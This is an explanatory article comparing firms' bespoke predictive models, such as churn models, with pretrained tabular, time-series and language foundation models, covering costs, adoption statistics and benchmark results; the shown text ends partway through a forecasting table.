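# From Bespoke Predictive Models to Foundation Models: Effects on Competition and Firms' Capabilities

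## What is the difference between a bespoke predictive model and a foundation model?

A predictive model is a program that estimates an unknown value from known ones. It might estimate the chance that a borrower defaults, next month's sales of a product, or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Until about 2022, a business that wanted such estimates usually trained a bespoke model, which is built from scratch on the firm's own records for one task. By contrast, a developer trains a foundation model once on a very broad body of data, and many firms then use it for many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term when the leading examples handled text and images. General models for tables and forecasts have followed, and since 2025 they have become a realistic alternative for predictions that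 firms used to produce in-house.

The kind of model a firm uses affects what it must be able to do itself and whom it depends on. The technical difference is easiest to see with the example of a retailer that wants to know which customers are about to leave.

### Training a bespoke model

Marketers call the loss of customers churn. A phone company can see it when a contract ends, but a shop has to decide how far a customer's purchases must fall before the customer counts as lost. *ChurnNet* (Saif, Maggiore and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule developed with Infocube, a digital marketing company that provided two of the paper's datasets. The researchers added up each customer's purchases by week and left out anyone who had bought something in fewer than 20 weeks, which cut the larger Infocube dataset from 937,507 customers to 395,894. They then compared 40 weeks of behaviour with the 20 weeks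 that followed. A customer counted as lost if average weekly spending and the number of purchases per week had both fallen below a set fraction of their earlier level. Under the strictest setting, which requires a fall of about 70% in both, 9% of the customers in that dataset counted as lost, compared with 13% under the loosest. The definition of churn is therefore partly a business decision, which has to be made however the model is trained.

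Next the retailer turns its raw history into features, the columns the model will use to predict. Mufti, Hammad and colleagues (2026) did this for a car-wash booking service in *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification*. They summarised 30 days of a customer's behaviour in 40 features, including the days since the last booking, the cancellation rate, the average discount and whether bookings were rising or falling. They then used the following 30 days to label the customer as having left or stayed. They repeated this for later periods, turning 401,164 bookings into 280,756 labelled rows. A retailer's table would look much the same.

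How well a model's test scores reflect real use depends a good deal on keeping the evidence strictly earlier than the outcome. Saif and colleagues gave their models 20 weeks of purchases per customer, and for customers who had left, they chose the 20 weeks that ended just before the purchases stopped. The retailer can't know that date in advance, so the models' test scores are probably somewhat better than they would be in use. Mufti and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing a date first and building features only from the days before it.

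The standard method for such a table is gradient-boosted trees. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026), two software packages for it, XGBoost and LightGBM, anchor most competitive churn systems. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the features (has the customer bought anything in the last three weeks?) that ends in a number. Boosting builds many such trees in sequence. It starts with the same score for every customer and converts scores into probabilities. If the current probability is 0.2 for a customer who in fact left, the error is 0.8; if that customer stayed, it is −0.2. The software fits the next tree to these errors and adds a fraction of its output to the score:

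new score = old score + learning rate × output of the new tree

Saif and colleagues used 100 trees, each at most four questions deep, and a learning rate of 0.1. The questions, their cut-off points and the numbers at the ends of the branches all come from the retailer's own records. Once training ends, the retailer can score a new customer without using the training data again.

The retailer tests the model on customers it kept out of training. Accuracy alone is misleading because, if 9% of customers leave, a program that always predicts "stays" is right 91% of the time. Analysts therefore look at precision, the share of flagged customers who left, and recall, the share of leavers the model flagged. On the larger Infocube dataset, under the strictest rule and with stayers removed until there were four for every leaver, XGBoost reached a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.57. The full dataset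 has about ten stayers for every leaver, so at the same rate of false alarms only a little over half of the flagged customers would be real leavers, and the retailer would send the rest vouchers they did not need.

The behaviour a bespoke model predicts drifts after deployment. Mufti and colleagues trained a model on data from 2024 and applied it unchanged to June and July 2025, and its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.1%. Such a loss is modest over half a year, but it is why firms retrain on a schedule. Firms also build a new model for every new question, since a churn model can't predict which parcels will be returned. Kong, Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, call this approach "per-dataset optimization".

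### Using a model that someone else pretrained

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, and the developer does it once. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside a neural network. For a leading language model, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

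Models for tables take far less computing to train. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) describe a tabular foundation model, which takes in a table's labelled rows and predicts the labels of the others. They pretrained it only on artificial tables. For each table, a generator drew a random network of causes and effects, produced data from it, added noise and gaps, and hid the labels of some rows for the model to predict. Training adjusted the weights to improve these predictions over roughly 39 million tables for the smallest version and 138 million for the largest. Each training run used between about 800 and 11,600 graphics-processor hours, spread over 8 to 64 processors.

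The retailer does none of this. It supplies the table of past customers, with their known outcomes, together with the rows for current customers, and gets back a probability for each. Kong and colleagues write the operation as

f_θ(D, x) ≈ p(y | x, D)

where D stands for the labelled rows, x for a new customer's features, y for the outcome and θ for the weights. In bespoke training, D determines the model. Here θ is the same for every user, and D is an input alongside x. This is in-context learning: prediction from examples that come with the request, with no change to the weights. Developers of tabular models also describe it as zero-shot, meaning that nobody has trained the model on the retailer's table, even though the request is full of the retailer's examples.

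With a foundation model, the retailer still has to decide what counts as leaving, build the table and test the predictions on customers whose outcomes it held back. It no longer has to train or tune a model, and drift is simpler to handle because it can swap old rows for recent ones without retraining.

*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that foundation models shift computation to prediction, when the model processes the whole context, and that this computation grows with the square of the number of rows. Qu and colleagues reduce this computation by storing the processed labelled rows so that later predictions can reuse them. Table size is also less of an obstacle than it was. The 395,894 customers in the Infocube dataset, with 40 features each, would make about 16 million cells. The larger Kumo Tabular models accept up to 150 million cells on one high-end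 processor, although their pretraining tables had at most 60,000 rows.

### Language models and time-series models

The same retailer could also use a language model, which its developer pretrains on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The user then gives the model instructions in plain language. It can draw on material that never reaches a customer table, such as an emailed complaint. *Context Matters* (2026), an article on automated invoice processing, explains that a model trained only on a firm's invoices treats words as cryptic symbols, so examples with apples and pears teach it nothing about grapes. A language model has already learned from other text that all of them are fruit. To use a language model on data that is already in a table, users have to write each row out as text. *TabICLv2* (2026) notes that this approach does less well than purpose-built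 tabular models when there are enough labelled rows.

Time-series models work on sequences of numbers over time. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes the older practice, in which a forecaster chose a model for each dataset, estimated its parameters and re-estimated them as new data arrived. The parameters are hard to estimate when the history is short. A time-series foundation model comes pretrained on a large, mixed collection of series, and the user supplies only the past values of the series to forecast. These models differ in how they turn numbers into tokens. Chronos sorts values into a fixed set of bins, which loses some precision, and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. TimesFM groups consecutive values into patches. A retailer would most obviously use such a model to forecast weekly sales,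 but it could also forecast a customer's weekly spending and apply its rule for when a customer has left to the forecast.

### Where the firm's data end up

A firm's data can affect the predictions of any of these models through the request or through the weights. In-context learning and retrieval use only the request. In retrieval, software searches the firm's documents when a question is asked and adds the relevant ones to the request. For invoices, *Context Matters* suggests fetching a few of the most similar past invoices with their accounting codes. The retailer might fetch a customer's recent complaints and the current returns policy.

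In fine-tuning, a firm updates a pretrained model's weights by continuing to train it on a smaller, usually labeled dataset for its own task. The same model can often be used with or without fine-tuning. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) applies one tabular model, TabPFN, to data on consumers' choices, once with its weights fixed and the examples in the context, and once after updating the weights on those consumers' past choices.

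Continued pre-training also changes the weights, but from a large body of domain text without labels. Chen et al. (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, give the objective, which is to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

over all the new text. It is the original pretraining objective with different reading matter. One project described in *Beyond Static Models* (2026) turned Meta's Llama 2 into a Japanese language model this way, on a mixture of Japanese and English. The mixture has a purpose: further training can damage what a model could do before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, report that replaying a small amount of the original data limits the damage. For the retailer, the new text might be product manuals and years of customer-service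 transcripts.

In post-training, the developer, or a firm with sufficient access, changes how a model behaves by training it further on worked examples, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for answers that a program can check. Many writers count fine-tuning as a form of post-training. A retailer could have its staff rank draft messages to wavering customers and train the model to write more like the drafts they prefer.

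| Method | What the retailer supplies | Where its data end up |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke training | Labelled customer table | In its own model |
| Pretraining by a developer | Nothing | Nowhere |
| In-context learning | Instructions, labelled examples | Only in the request |
| Retrieval | Documents that software fetches for each question | Only in the request |
| Fine-tuning | Labelled examples of one task | In the weights |
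| Continued pre-training | Large body of unlabelled text | In the weights |
| Post-training | Examples, rankings or rewards | In the weights |

If a customer asks the retailer to erase their records, deleting their row is enough to keep them out of the next in-context prediction, but a fine-tuned model keeps any influence the row had until someone retrains it. Although in-context prediction uses the row only in the request, the supplier may reuse requests afterwards. Developers often gather user feedback and use it in later rounds of fine-tuning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the retailer also has to check what the contract allows the supplier to do with its requests.

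### Supplier's interface or open weights

A firm can use a foundation model in two main ways. Through a supplier's programming interface (API), it sends requests to the supplier's computers and receives answers. With open weights, it downloads the model's parameters and runs the model itself. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) describes the trade-off for researchers who classify text, and it also applies to a retailer. An API is easy to use, but each call costs money, the data leave the user's machine, and the model's behaviour may change over time. A downloaded model keeps the data in-house and does not change, but the firm must provide the hardware and staff to run it.

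A firm's access to a model also limits which methods it can use. In-context learning and retrieval need only an interface. Fine-tuning through an interface requires the supplier's permission, and the supplier holds the weights that the firm's data have shaped. The supplier can also withdraw that permission. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed OpenAI's GPT-5 as its example of a model that customers could fine-tune through an API. On 7 May OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

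Once people have downloaded open weights, the developer cannot recall them in this way or make sure that corrections reach every copy. A firm that runs its own copy has to find and install corrections itself.

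## Why were firms expected to train their own models, and what do they do now?

Before about 2022, firms had few places to rent predictions about their own customers, and the advice managers read reflected this. Two accounts were especially influential. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, of the University of Toronto, based theirs on the price of prediction, while Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani, of Harvard Business School, based theirs on how digital firms organise their work. Both gave managers reasons to collect data and build models on it, and both mostly assumed that the firm using a model would also train it.

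### AI as cheap prediction

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) compares machine learning with the semiconductor, which made arithmetic cheap. Cheap arithmetic lowered the cost of accounting and data analysis, which had always needed a lot of it. Engineers also began to use arithmetic for new purposes such as photography, where digital cameras replaced film chemistry. The economists expected cheap prediction to spread in the same way. They define prediction as using the information one has to produce information one lacks, which includes diagnosing a disease as well as forecasting sales. It also includes driving, if engineers treat the task as predicting what a human driver would do.

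When the price of something falls, its substitutes lose value and its complements, the things people use with it, gain value. *What to Expect From Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) gives the example of golf, where cheaper clubs raise demand for balls. The main substitute for machine prediction is human prediction. The complements of machine prediction are data, the action that follows a prediction, and judgement, which means deciding what each possible outcome is worth.

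Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) give a formal version in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Judgement is the effort of working out what the risky action would pay in each state. For example, a retailer can send a customer a $5 voucher or do nothing. Suppose that 9% of customers are about to leave, that the voucher always keeps them, and that keeping one is worth $40. Sending everyone a voucher would lose $5 − 0.09 × $40, or $1.40 per customer, so without a prediction the retailer sends none. With a perfect prediction it sends vouchers only to those about to leave, and gains 0.09 × ($40 − $5), or $3.15 per customer. The retailer needs both the prediction and the $40 figure to make this gain. Prediction and judgement each raise the other's value, as long as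 judgement is not too difficult.

Readers of the 2016 article objected that a machine able to predict what people would decide replaces judgement instead of complementing it. The economists had already conceded part of this, since they expected some judgement tasks to become prediction tasks. Developers make this change when they post-train a language model on people's preferences between answers. The value of judgement therefore rises only for decisions that machines can't yet predict, and which decisions those are changes over time.

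The advice to build appears most plainly in McKinsey's *The economics of artificial intelligence* (2018), a commentary adapted from an interview with Agrawal. Agrawal argues that cheaper prediction makes a company's data more valuable, because data are a complement to prediction. He tells managers to break their workflows into tasks, pick out those with a large element of prediction, and rank them by the return on "building a prediction machine to do each task". This assumes that the company builds a separate machine for each task. Agrawal also advises firms to track the outcome of each decision and feed it back into the system. A firm that rents a model with fixed weights can do this only by including examples in its requests, unless the supplier lets it fine-tune the model.

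The economic argument doesn't depend on that assumption, however. Agrawal's example of a complement is a start-up that forecast demand for perishable food such as yogurt. The forecasts were accurate but worth nothing until a grocer used them to decide how much to order. The grocer's judgement gained value even though another company supplied the prediction. The claim about data is less secure, because a grocer's sales history is indispensable if someone must train a model on it, but less important if a general model has already learned from other series and needs only recent sales. In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (2024), the three economists extended their account to generative AI and still held that success depends on relevant data and business judgement.

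### The firm as an AI factory

In *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020), Iansiti and Lakhani place the models at the centre of the firm and call that centre an AI factory. Wladawsky-Berger (2020), a technology writer, lists its four parts. A data pipeline gathers, cleans and combines data. Algorithm development produces predictions from the data, and an experimentation platform tests whether acting on the predictions has the intended effect. Software infrastructure connects all of this to staff and customers. The Next Web (2021) illustrates the pipeline with BlueDot, a company that tracks disease outbreaks. BlueDot trains and runs its system on hundreds of sources, including flight records, livestock health reports and satellite climate data, and much of its effort goes into gathering and unifying them.

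Amazon is the main example of a firm that benefits from training its own model. In a shop, staff who are good at selling fishing rods are not usually good at selling baby clothes, so a bigger range means hiring and training more people. Amazon's recommendation software instead learns from what earlier customers bought and which products they bought together. Every purchase adds to its training data, and what it learns from a customer's taste in books also helps it suggest clothing. Better suggestions lead to more purchases and therefore more data. Amazon benefits from this cycle because it trains the algorithm on data from its own operations. If a supplier trained the model for many retailers, some of the benefit would go to Amazon's competitors.

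In Agrawal and colleagues' account, a firm could replace an in-house model with a bought one and still profit from its judgement, whereas in Iansiti and Lakhani's AI factory, developing algorithms is one of the firm's purposes. Their book does include an exception in Walmart, which was trying to catch up with Amazon and in July 2018 announced a partnership with Microsoft that gave it access to AI capabilities on demand. Iansiti and Lakhani also point out that the AI behind the growth of firms such as Facebook and Tencent was not very sophisticated, which made in-house development look feasible for ordinary companies with enough data and a few good engineers.

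### When owning is cheaper than renting

A firm with bespoke models pays to build and maintain each of them, whereas a developer spreads the cost of a general model over all its users. For a firm with several prediction tasks, the yearly cost of owning is

cost of owning = sum over tasks of (F + c × q)

where F is the yearly fixed cost of one model (its build cost divided by its years of use, plus retraining and monitoring), c is the computing cost of one prediction, and q is the number of predictions a year. The yearly cost of renting a general model is

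cost of renting = sum over tasks of (A + p × q)

where A is the yearly cost of adapting the model to a task, which includes preparing examples and testing the results, and p is the supplier's price per prediction. To cover its costs, the supplier needs a price of at least

p = s + P / Q

where s is the cost of running one prediction, P the cost of pretraining, and Q the number of predictions the supplier sells to all its customers over the model's life. The amounts in the next four paragraphs are illustrative. If pretraining costs $300 million and 10,000 firms each buy 20 million predictions, the pretraining share of the price is $0.0015 per prediction. A single firm that bore the whole cost for its own 20 million predictions would pay $15 for each.

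For one task, owning becomes cheaper than renting when the number of predictions a year passes

q* = (F − A) / (p − c)

Suppose the retailer spends $90,000 on a churn model, about three months' pay for an engineer on $360,000 a year. It uses the model for three years and spends $20,000 a year on upkeep, so F is $50,000 a year. Adapting a general model costs $10,000 a year. A prediction costs $0.0002 on the retailer's own model and $0.0022 from the supplier. The break-even volume is $40,000 / $0.002, or 20 million predictions a year. A retailer with 400,000 customers reaches that volume by scoring all of them about once a week.

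The retailer could also download an open-weight general model and run it. Suppose adaptation costs the same $10,000, hardware and staff cost $25,000 a year, and each prediction costs $0.0006 because a general model needs more computing than a set of small trees.

| Retailer scores 400,000 customers | Predictions a year | Bespoke model | Rented general model | Open-weight general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
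| Monthly | 4.8 million | $50,960 | $20,560 | $37,880 |
| Weekly | 20.8 million | $54,160 | $55,760 | $47,480 |
| Daily | 146 million | $79,200 | $331,200 | $122,600 |

With these amounts, renting is cheapest up to about 16 million predictions a year and the bespoke model is cheapest above 37.5 million. In between, running a general open-weight model that someone else pretrained is cheapest. With 20 tasks the size of the monthly one, bespoke models would cost about $1.02 million a year and renting about $411,000. The open-weight model would cost about $283,000 if one set of hardware could serve all 20 tasks, because the retailer would pay the $25,000 only once. Bespoke models therefore suit a firm with one very large task, such as a payment company checking every transaction for fraud, and general models suit a firm with many small tasks.

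The break-even volume between the bespoke and the rented model also depends on prices. It rises from 20 million to about 44 million if the supplier halves its price, and falls to 7.5 million if the yearly cost of a bespoke model halves instead. The comparison assumes that both models predict equally well. The next section examines that assumption and the break-even volumes that researchers have measured for forecasting models.

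Pretraining costs matter much less for tabular models than for language models. At an illustrative $3 per graphics-processor hour, the largest training run for the Kumo Tabular models would have cost roughly $35,000, an amount many retailers could pay. By using someone else's tabular model, they probably save mostly the salaries of the researchers who designed the artificial training tables and the cost of failed runs.

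The best-known cost estimates for generative AI come from Gartner, a research company that sells advice to firms deciding whether to buy, adapt or build. According to Communications of the ACM's *GenAI* (2025), Gartner estimates that building a custom model from scratch costs $8 million to $20 million up front and $11,000 to $21,000 per user per year. A firm that buys licences instead pays between $100,000 and $200,000 at the start, then between $280 and $550 a year for each user. Adapting an application to a firm's own content costs $750,000 to $1 million up front and $1,300 to $11,000 per user per year. For 1,000 users over three years, the total is about $0.9 million to $1.9 million for buying, $4.7 million to $34 million for adapting and $41 million to $83 million for building.

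On these figures, building a custom model is more expensive at any volume, because it costs more up front and more per user. A firm that builds its own language model therefore needs a reason other than cost, and the article suggests dependence on specialised knowledge or proprietary information. The retailer's churn model was different because small decision trees are very cheap to run.

### How many firms build and how many buy

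Most firms never followed the advice to build models, because most did not use AI at all. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 7.7% of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2021 and 8.1% in 2023, as The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports. The share then rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, so nearly all the growth came after general language models had become widely available. The most common AI activity in 2025 was analysing written language, which 11.8% of enterprises did, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Language models made this much easier, but firms could already analyse text with bespoke models, and the figures do not separate the two. The share of firms using AI ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania.

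Some national statistics offices also publish how firms obtained their AI. In one table from Spain's office, INE, 25.5% of enterprises, almost certainly meaning those that use AI, had AI developed by their own employees. The share was 21.8% for firms with 10 to 49 employees and 33.9% for those with 250 or more. Large firms build their own AI more often, which fits the idea that a model's fixed cost is easier to recover over many predictions, but most still do not. The overall share is 25.7% in another INE table and 22.0% in a further one, and both label the category as firms that "purchase AI software or systems that are developed by their own employees". This wording makes it hard to be more exact, because an application that staff built on a rented language model might well count as developed in-house.

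Eurostat's data on firms without AI suggest that a lack of skills holds back more of them than cost does. Among firms with 50 to 249 employees, 10.5% cited a lack of technical expertise, 6.4% cited problems such as incompatible equipment or software, and 5.7% cited cost (Euronews, 2026). The share citing expertise was highest in Denmark, at 15.4%, even though Danish firms use AI more than any others in the EU. Firms using general models do not need to know how to train one, but they still need people who can choose a model, connect it to existing systems and check its output.

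British finance offers the clearest comparison over time, because the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, have surveyed the industry four times since 2019. Third parties supplied 17% of firms' AI uses in 2022 and a third by 2024, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. In 2022, then, most firms using AI in this industry, which is rich in data and analysts, were building it themselves. The advice of 2016 to 2020 suited banks and insurers fairly well but hardly suited the average European company.

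Firms were buying specialised models as well as general ones, so the rise in bought systems is not the same as a shift to foundation models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models accounted for 17% of uses. Even if firms had bought every one of these, about half of the third-party uses would still have been something else, such as a fraud detector that a vendor had trained for one purpose. Many of the remaining 83% of uses were probably predictive models of the older kind.

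The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October 2026. The share of firms using AI had risen to 86%, from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to Jakubowski (2026), *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that matter most to the firms. This figure is not comparable with the one-third share in 2024, which covers all uses of AI. It shows that firms buy AI for central functions as well as peripheral ones, though 47% of their most important systems did not come from a third party.

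The survey's scope also widened from machine learning in 2022 to artificial intelligence in 2024, when, as Tech Monitor notes, it included questions about generative AI for the first time. Some of the growth in use between those editions may therefore come from the wider questions. In 2024, 118 firms responded. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that about 100 completed the full questionnaire in 2026. Firms report their own use, so a few large institutions that classify their systems differently could shift the percentages noticeably.

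In the United States, the measured share of firms using AI depends heavily on the survey question. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites research in which 7% of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, but 17% said they used it in any business function. A retailer whose marketing staff draft emails with a language model would probably answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Firms can use AI this way without training a model, so surveys that leave out such use miss much of what general models have added.

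Official statistics do not record how much firms spend on building models compared with buying them, and commercial estimates cover only purchases. Gartner put spending on purchased generative models at $1.4 billion in 2023 and $5.7 billion in 2024, and in July 2025 it forecast $14.2 billion for that year. The Next Platform's *Will Companies Build Or Buy Their GenAI Models?* (2025) points out that such totals omit what companies spend on their own models, just as market researchers have long left out software that firms write in-house. The growth in purchases is therefore evidence that firms are buying more, but not that they are building less. Gartner also expected half of the generative models that enterprises use in 2027 to be specific to an industry or business function, up from 1% in 2024. Because Gartner sells advice on choosing models, it has some interest in the market being hard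 to navigate.

Dividing firms into those that build AI and those that buy it also misses much of what companies now do. Castellacci, who classifies each application of AI instead of each firm, describes how the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP also sells to KPMG's competitors. KPMG gave it 200,000 pages of its own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG trained no model, so a survey would count the assistant as bought, although KPMG's own staff chose which of three million documents to give it.

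## Can a general model predict as well as one a firm trains itself?

The cost comparison above assumed that a bespoke model and a general one predict equally well. When they do not, the break-even volume moves. Suppose that decisions based on the firm's own model are worth v dollars more per prediction than decisions based on a rented one. Owning then pays above

q* = (F − A) / (p − c + v)

predictions a year. With the retailer's illustrative amounts, a v of $0.002 halves the break-even volume from 20 million predictions to 10 million. If the rented model is better by $0.001 per prediction, the volume doubles to 40 million, and if it is better by $0.002 or more, owning never pays. These sums are tiny next to what predictions can be worth: in the voucher example, a perfect prediction gained $3.15 per customer. For most firms, then, accuracy matters more than the price of computing. How general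 models compare on accuracy depends on whether the task involves tables, forecasts or text.

### How a tabular foundation model works

Kumo Tabular, which NVIDIA released in November 2026, learned from the artificial tables described in the first section. Qu and colleagues' generator first chooses a table's size, up to 100 columns, and draws a random causal graph, a network of points joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. It places the columns at random points, including the column to predict, so that column can be a cause of some columns and an effect of others. Points without a column act as hidden influences. The generator then fills the starting points with random numbers and follows the arrows. At each point, it combines the incoming values using a random function, which may be a small neural network, a set of decision trees or one of six other kinds.

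The result would be too clean to resemble business records, so the generator adds measurement noise, groups of columns that move together like the answers to a questionnaire, and codes with hundreds of possible values. In about a quarter of the tables it also deletes values, sometimes in a pattern, as when a laboratory records a test only for patients with a certain diagnosis. Finally, the generator uses a small set of decision trees to predict the chosen column. If their predictions are not reliably better than guessing the average, it discards the table and draws another.

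Each finished table becomes one exercise, in which the model outputs a probability for each possible value of a hidden label. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct value, so it is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training lowers this loss, starting with tables of 1,024 rows and moving on to much longer ones.

The loss is lowest on average when the model's output equals what statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution:

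p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

D is the labelled rows, x the features of a new row and y its unknown label. φ is one complete way of generating a table, with its graph, functions and noise. p(φ | D) is the probability that φ produced the firm's table, which combines how often the generator draws φ with how well φ explains the labelled rows. The formula averages the predictions for the new row from every process that could have produced the table, with more weight on the processes that fit the table better. There are too many processes to compute this average directly, but the network learns to output something close to it in one step.

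A small example shows the appeal and the limit of this approach. Suppose the generator knew only two kinds of shop, equally common. In shop A, 60% of customers who have bought nothing for three weeks are leaving, and in shop B, 20% are. A retailer's table has ten such customers, of whom five left. That result is about 7.6 times as likely in shop A as in shop B, so the model gives shop A a weight of 0.88 and predicts 0.88 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.2, or 0.55, for the next silent customer. Ten rows are enough for a sensible prediction because the model learned in training what shops are like. Now suppose the table has 100 silent customers, of whom 50 left. The weight on shop A rises almost to 1 and the prediction to 0.60, although only half of the customers left. A bespoke model that simply used the share who left would be more accurate here. Real generators produce a vast range of processes, so the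 effect is much weaker in practice, but a bespoke model is most likely to predict better when a firm has a very large table with unusual patterns.

When the retailer gives Kumo Tabular data on its past and current customers, one network turns each row into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the largest version. It alternates between comparing values within a column, which helps show whether 40 days since the last purchase is long for this shop, and combining values within a row. Both steps use attention, an operation that lets each item draw on others according to their relevance. A second network then combines each current customer's row with information from past customers' rows, which include their outcomes, and a final layer turns the result into a probability. Current customers cannot affect one another's predictions. The largest version repeats the whole process 16 times, with the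 columns reordered and rescaled, and averages the results.

### Results on tables

TabArena is a public ranking of methods on 51 real datasets, which have between 748 and 150,000 rows. The methods predict a category in 38 of the datasets and a number in the other 13. The benchmark holds out rows for each method to predict and repeats this over 816 splits. It rates the methods with the Elo system from chess, counting the method with the lower error on a split as the winner. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 300-point lead to about 85%.

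Kong and colleagues ranked Google's TabFM among 67 configurations. The table shows results for five of them, with each method's typical error (the geometric mean across datasets; lower is better).

| Method | Trained on each dataset? | Elo, categories | Typical error, categories | Elo, numbers | Typical error, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | No | 1,769 | 0.0957 | 2,055 | 16.40 |
| TabPFN-3 | No | 1,642 | 0.1050 | 1,867 | 16.51 |
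| TabICLv2 | No | 1,586 | 0.1060 | 1,724 | 16.78 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 | Yes | 1,670 | 0.1010 | 1,851 | 16.78 |
| RealMLP, tuned | Yes | 1,437 | 0.1161 | 1,623 | 17.09 |

The company Prior Labs makes TabPFN-3, and NVIDIA built Kumo Tabular on the open model TabICLv2. AutoGluon trains many models on each dataset and combines them, while RealMLP is a single neural network with settings tuned for each dataset. Gradient-boosted trees rated below all five, even after tuning.

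The gap in error is smaller than one would expect from the ratings, especially for predictions of numbers. TabFM's typical error is 18% below that of the tuned RealMLP when predicting categories but only 4% below when predicting numbers. TabPFN-3's is 10% and 3% below. Compared with AutoGluon, which a firm can run without much expertise, TabFM's typical error is only 5% and 2% lower.

Qu and colleagues report a later TabArena ranking with 97 entries, in which the strongest tuned trees and neural networks rate more than 300 points below every size of Kumo Tabular. Ratings from the two rankings are not comparable, because each depends on which methods took part. The best general models are much closer to one another. The largest Kumo Tabular rates 1,962 and LimiX-2, another general model, rates 1,952, and Kumo Tabular won 49% of their direct comparisons. A firm choosing between them has more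 reason to consider speed, since Kumo Tabular predicts about 36 times faster on the same hardware.

BeyondArena is closer to the conditions a firm faces. Its 142 datasets have between 104 and about a million training rows. On 21 of them, methods have to predict later rows from earlier ones. On another 18, they have to predict rows from groups missing from the labelled data, as when a retailer opens a new store. On a scale that sets XGBoost at 1,000 points, the largest Kumo Tabular scored 1,426, which corresponds to beating XGBoost in about 92% of comparisons. TabPFN-3.5, the successor to TabPFN-3, scored 1,376 and took about 1.7 times as long to predict.

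Bespoke models did better on some parts of BeyondArena. Where the groups were new, Kumo Tabular came fourth, behind tuned and combined versions of RealMLP, the neural network TabM, and LightGBM's trees. On tables with more than 100,000 training rows, it came ninth, behind TabPFN-3.5 and seven bespoke methods. The first section's retailer, with 395,894 customers, is in this range. Kumo Tabular would accept its table but use a sample of only 200,000 customers in each of the 16 passes.

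Prior Labs reports a better result at this size in *TabPFN-3* (2026), where its model beat gradient-boosted trees tuned for eight hours on datasets with up to a million rows and 200 columns. Prior Labs sells access to the model and relied partly on internal benchmarks. But Qu and colleagues, most of whom work for a competitor, also rank the model's successor above their own model on large tables. The published evidence conflicts for datasets of several hundred thousand labelled rows, so a firm with that much data should still train a tree model for comparison.

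Developers of general models supplied much of this evidence and have some freedom in how they present it. Qu and colleagues used parts of TabArena and BeyondArena while developing Kumo Tabular, and its confidence interval overlaps with the runner-up's on both rankings. This is a good reason to doubt the exact order at the top, but only a weak one to doubt the model's 300-point lead over tuned trees on TabArena. Kong and colleagues' ranking shows a similar lead for their own model.

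Data preparation can still improve a general model's predictions. Kong and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google language model, spend up to six hours per dataset writing and testing preparation code for TabFM, whose weights stayed fixed. Error fell on 41 of the 51 datasets, and by more than 10% on ten of them. On a dataset of diabetes patients, for example, the program grouped diagnosis codes into their official chapters. The median error fell by 2.14% where the final program changed the table and by only 0.27% where it did not. Knowing what the columns mean is still useful, although a language model can now supply some of that knowledge.

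### Results on forecasts

In forecasting, simple bespoke methods are harder to beat, partly because some of them need very little history. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, measured how much. Their break-even point is different from the yearly volume of predictions used above. It is the amount of history a bespoke method needs to catch up:

n* = the smallest n at which error(bespoke method trained on n observations) ≤ error(general model, zero-shot)

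Jerome and Simon compared six general models with four standard methods on 30 public datasets, from hourly electricity use to monthly hospital figures. One standard method repeats the last season. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving recent ones more weight. ARIMA predicts from past values and past errors, and XGBoost uses decision trees on recent values and calendar features. The researchers trained the standard methods on six different shares of the training history, from 2% to 100%, and expressed each error as a multiple of the error from repeating the last season.

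| When a standard method caught up | Datasets | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 | – |
| With 5% of the history or less | 6 | 21 to 6,324 |
| With 20% to 100% of the history | 8 | 24 to 22,177 |

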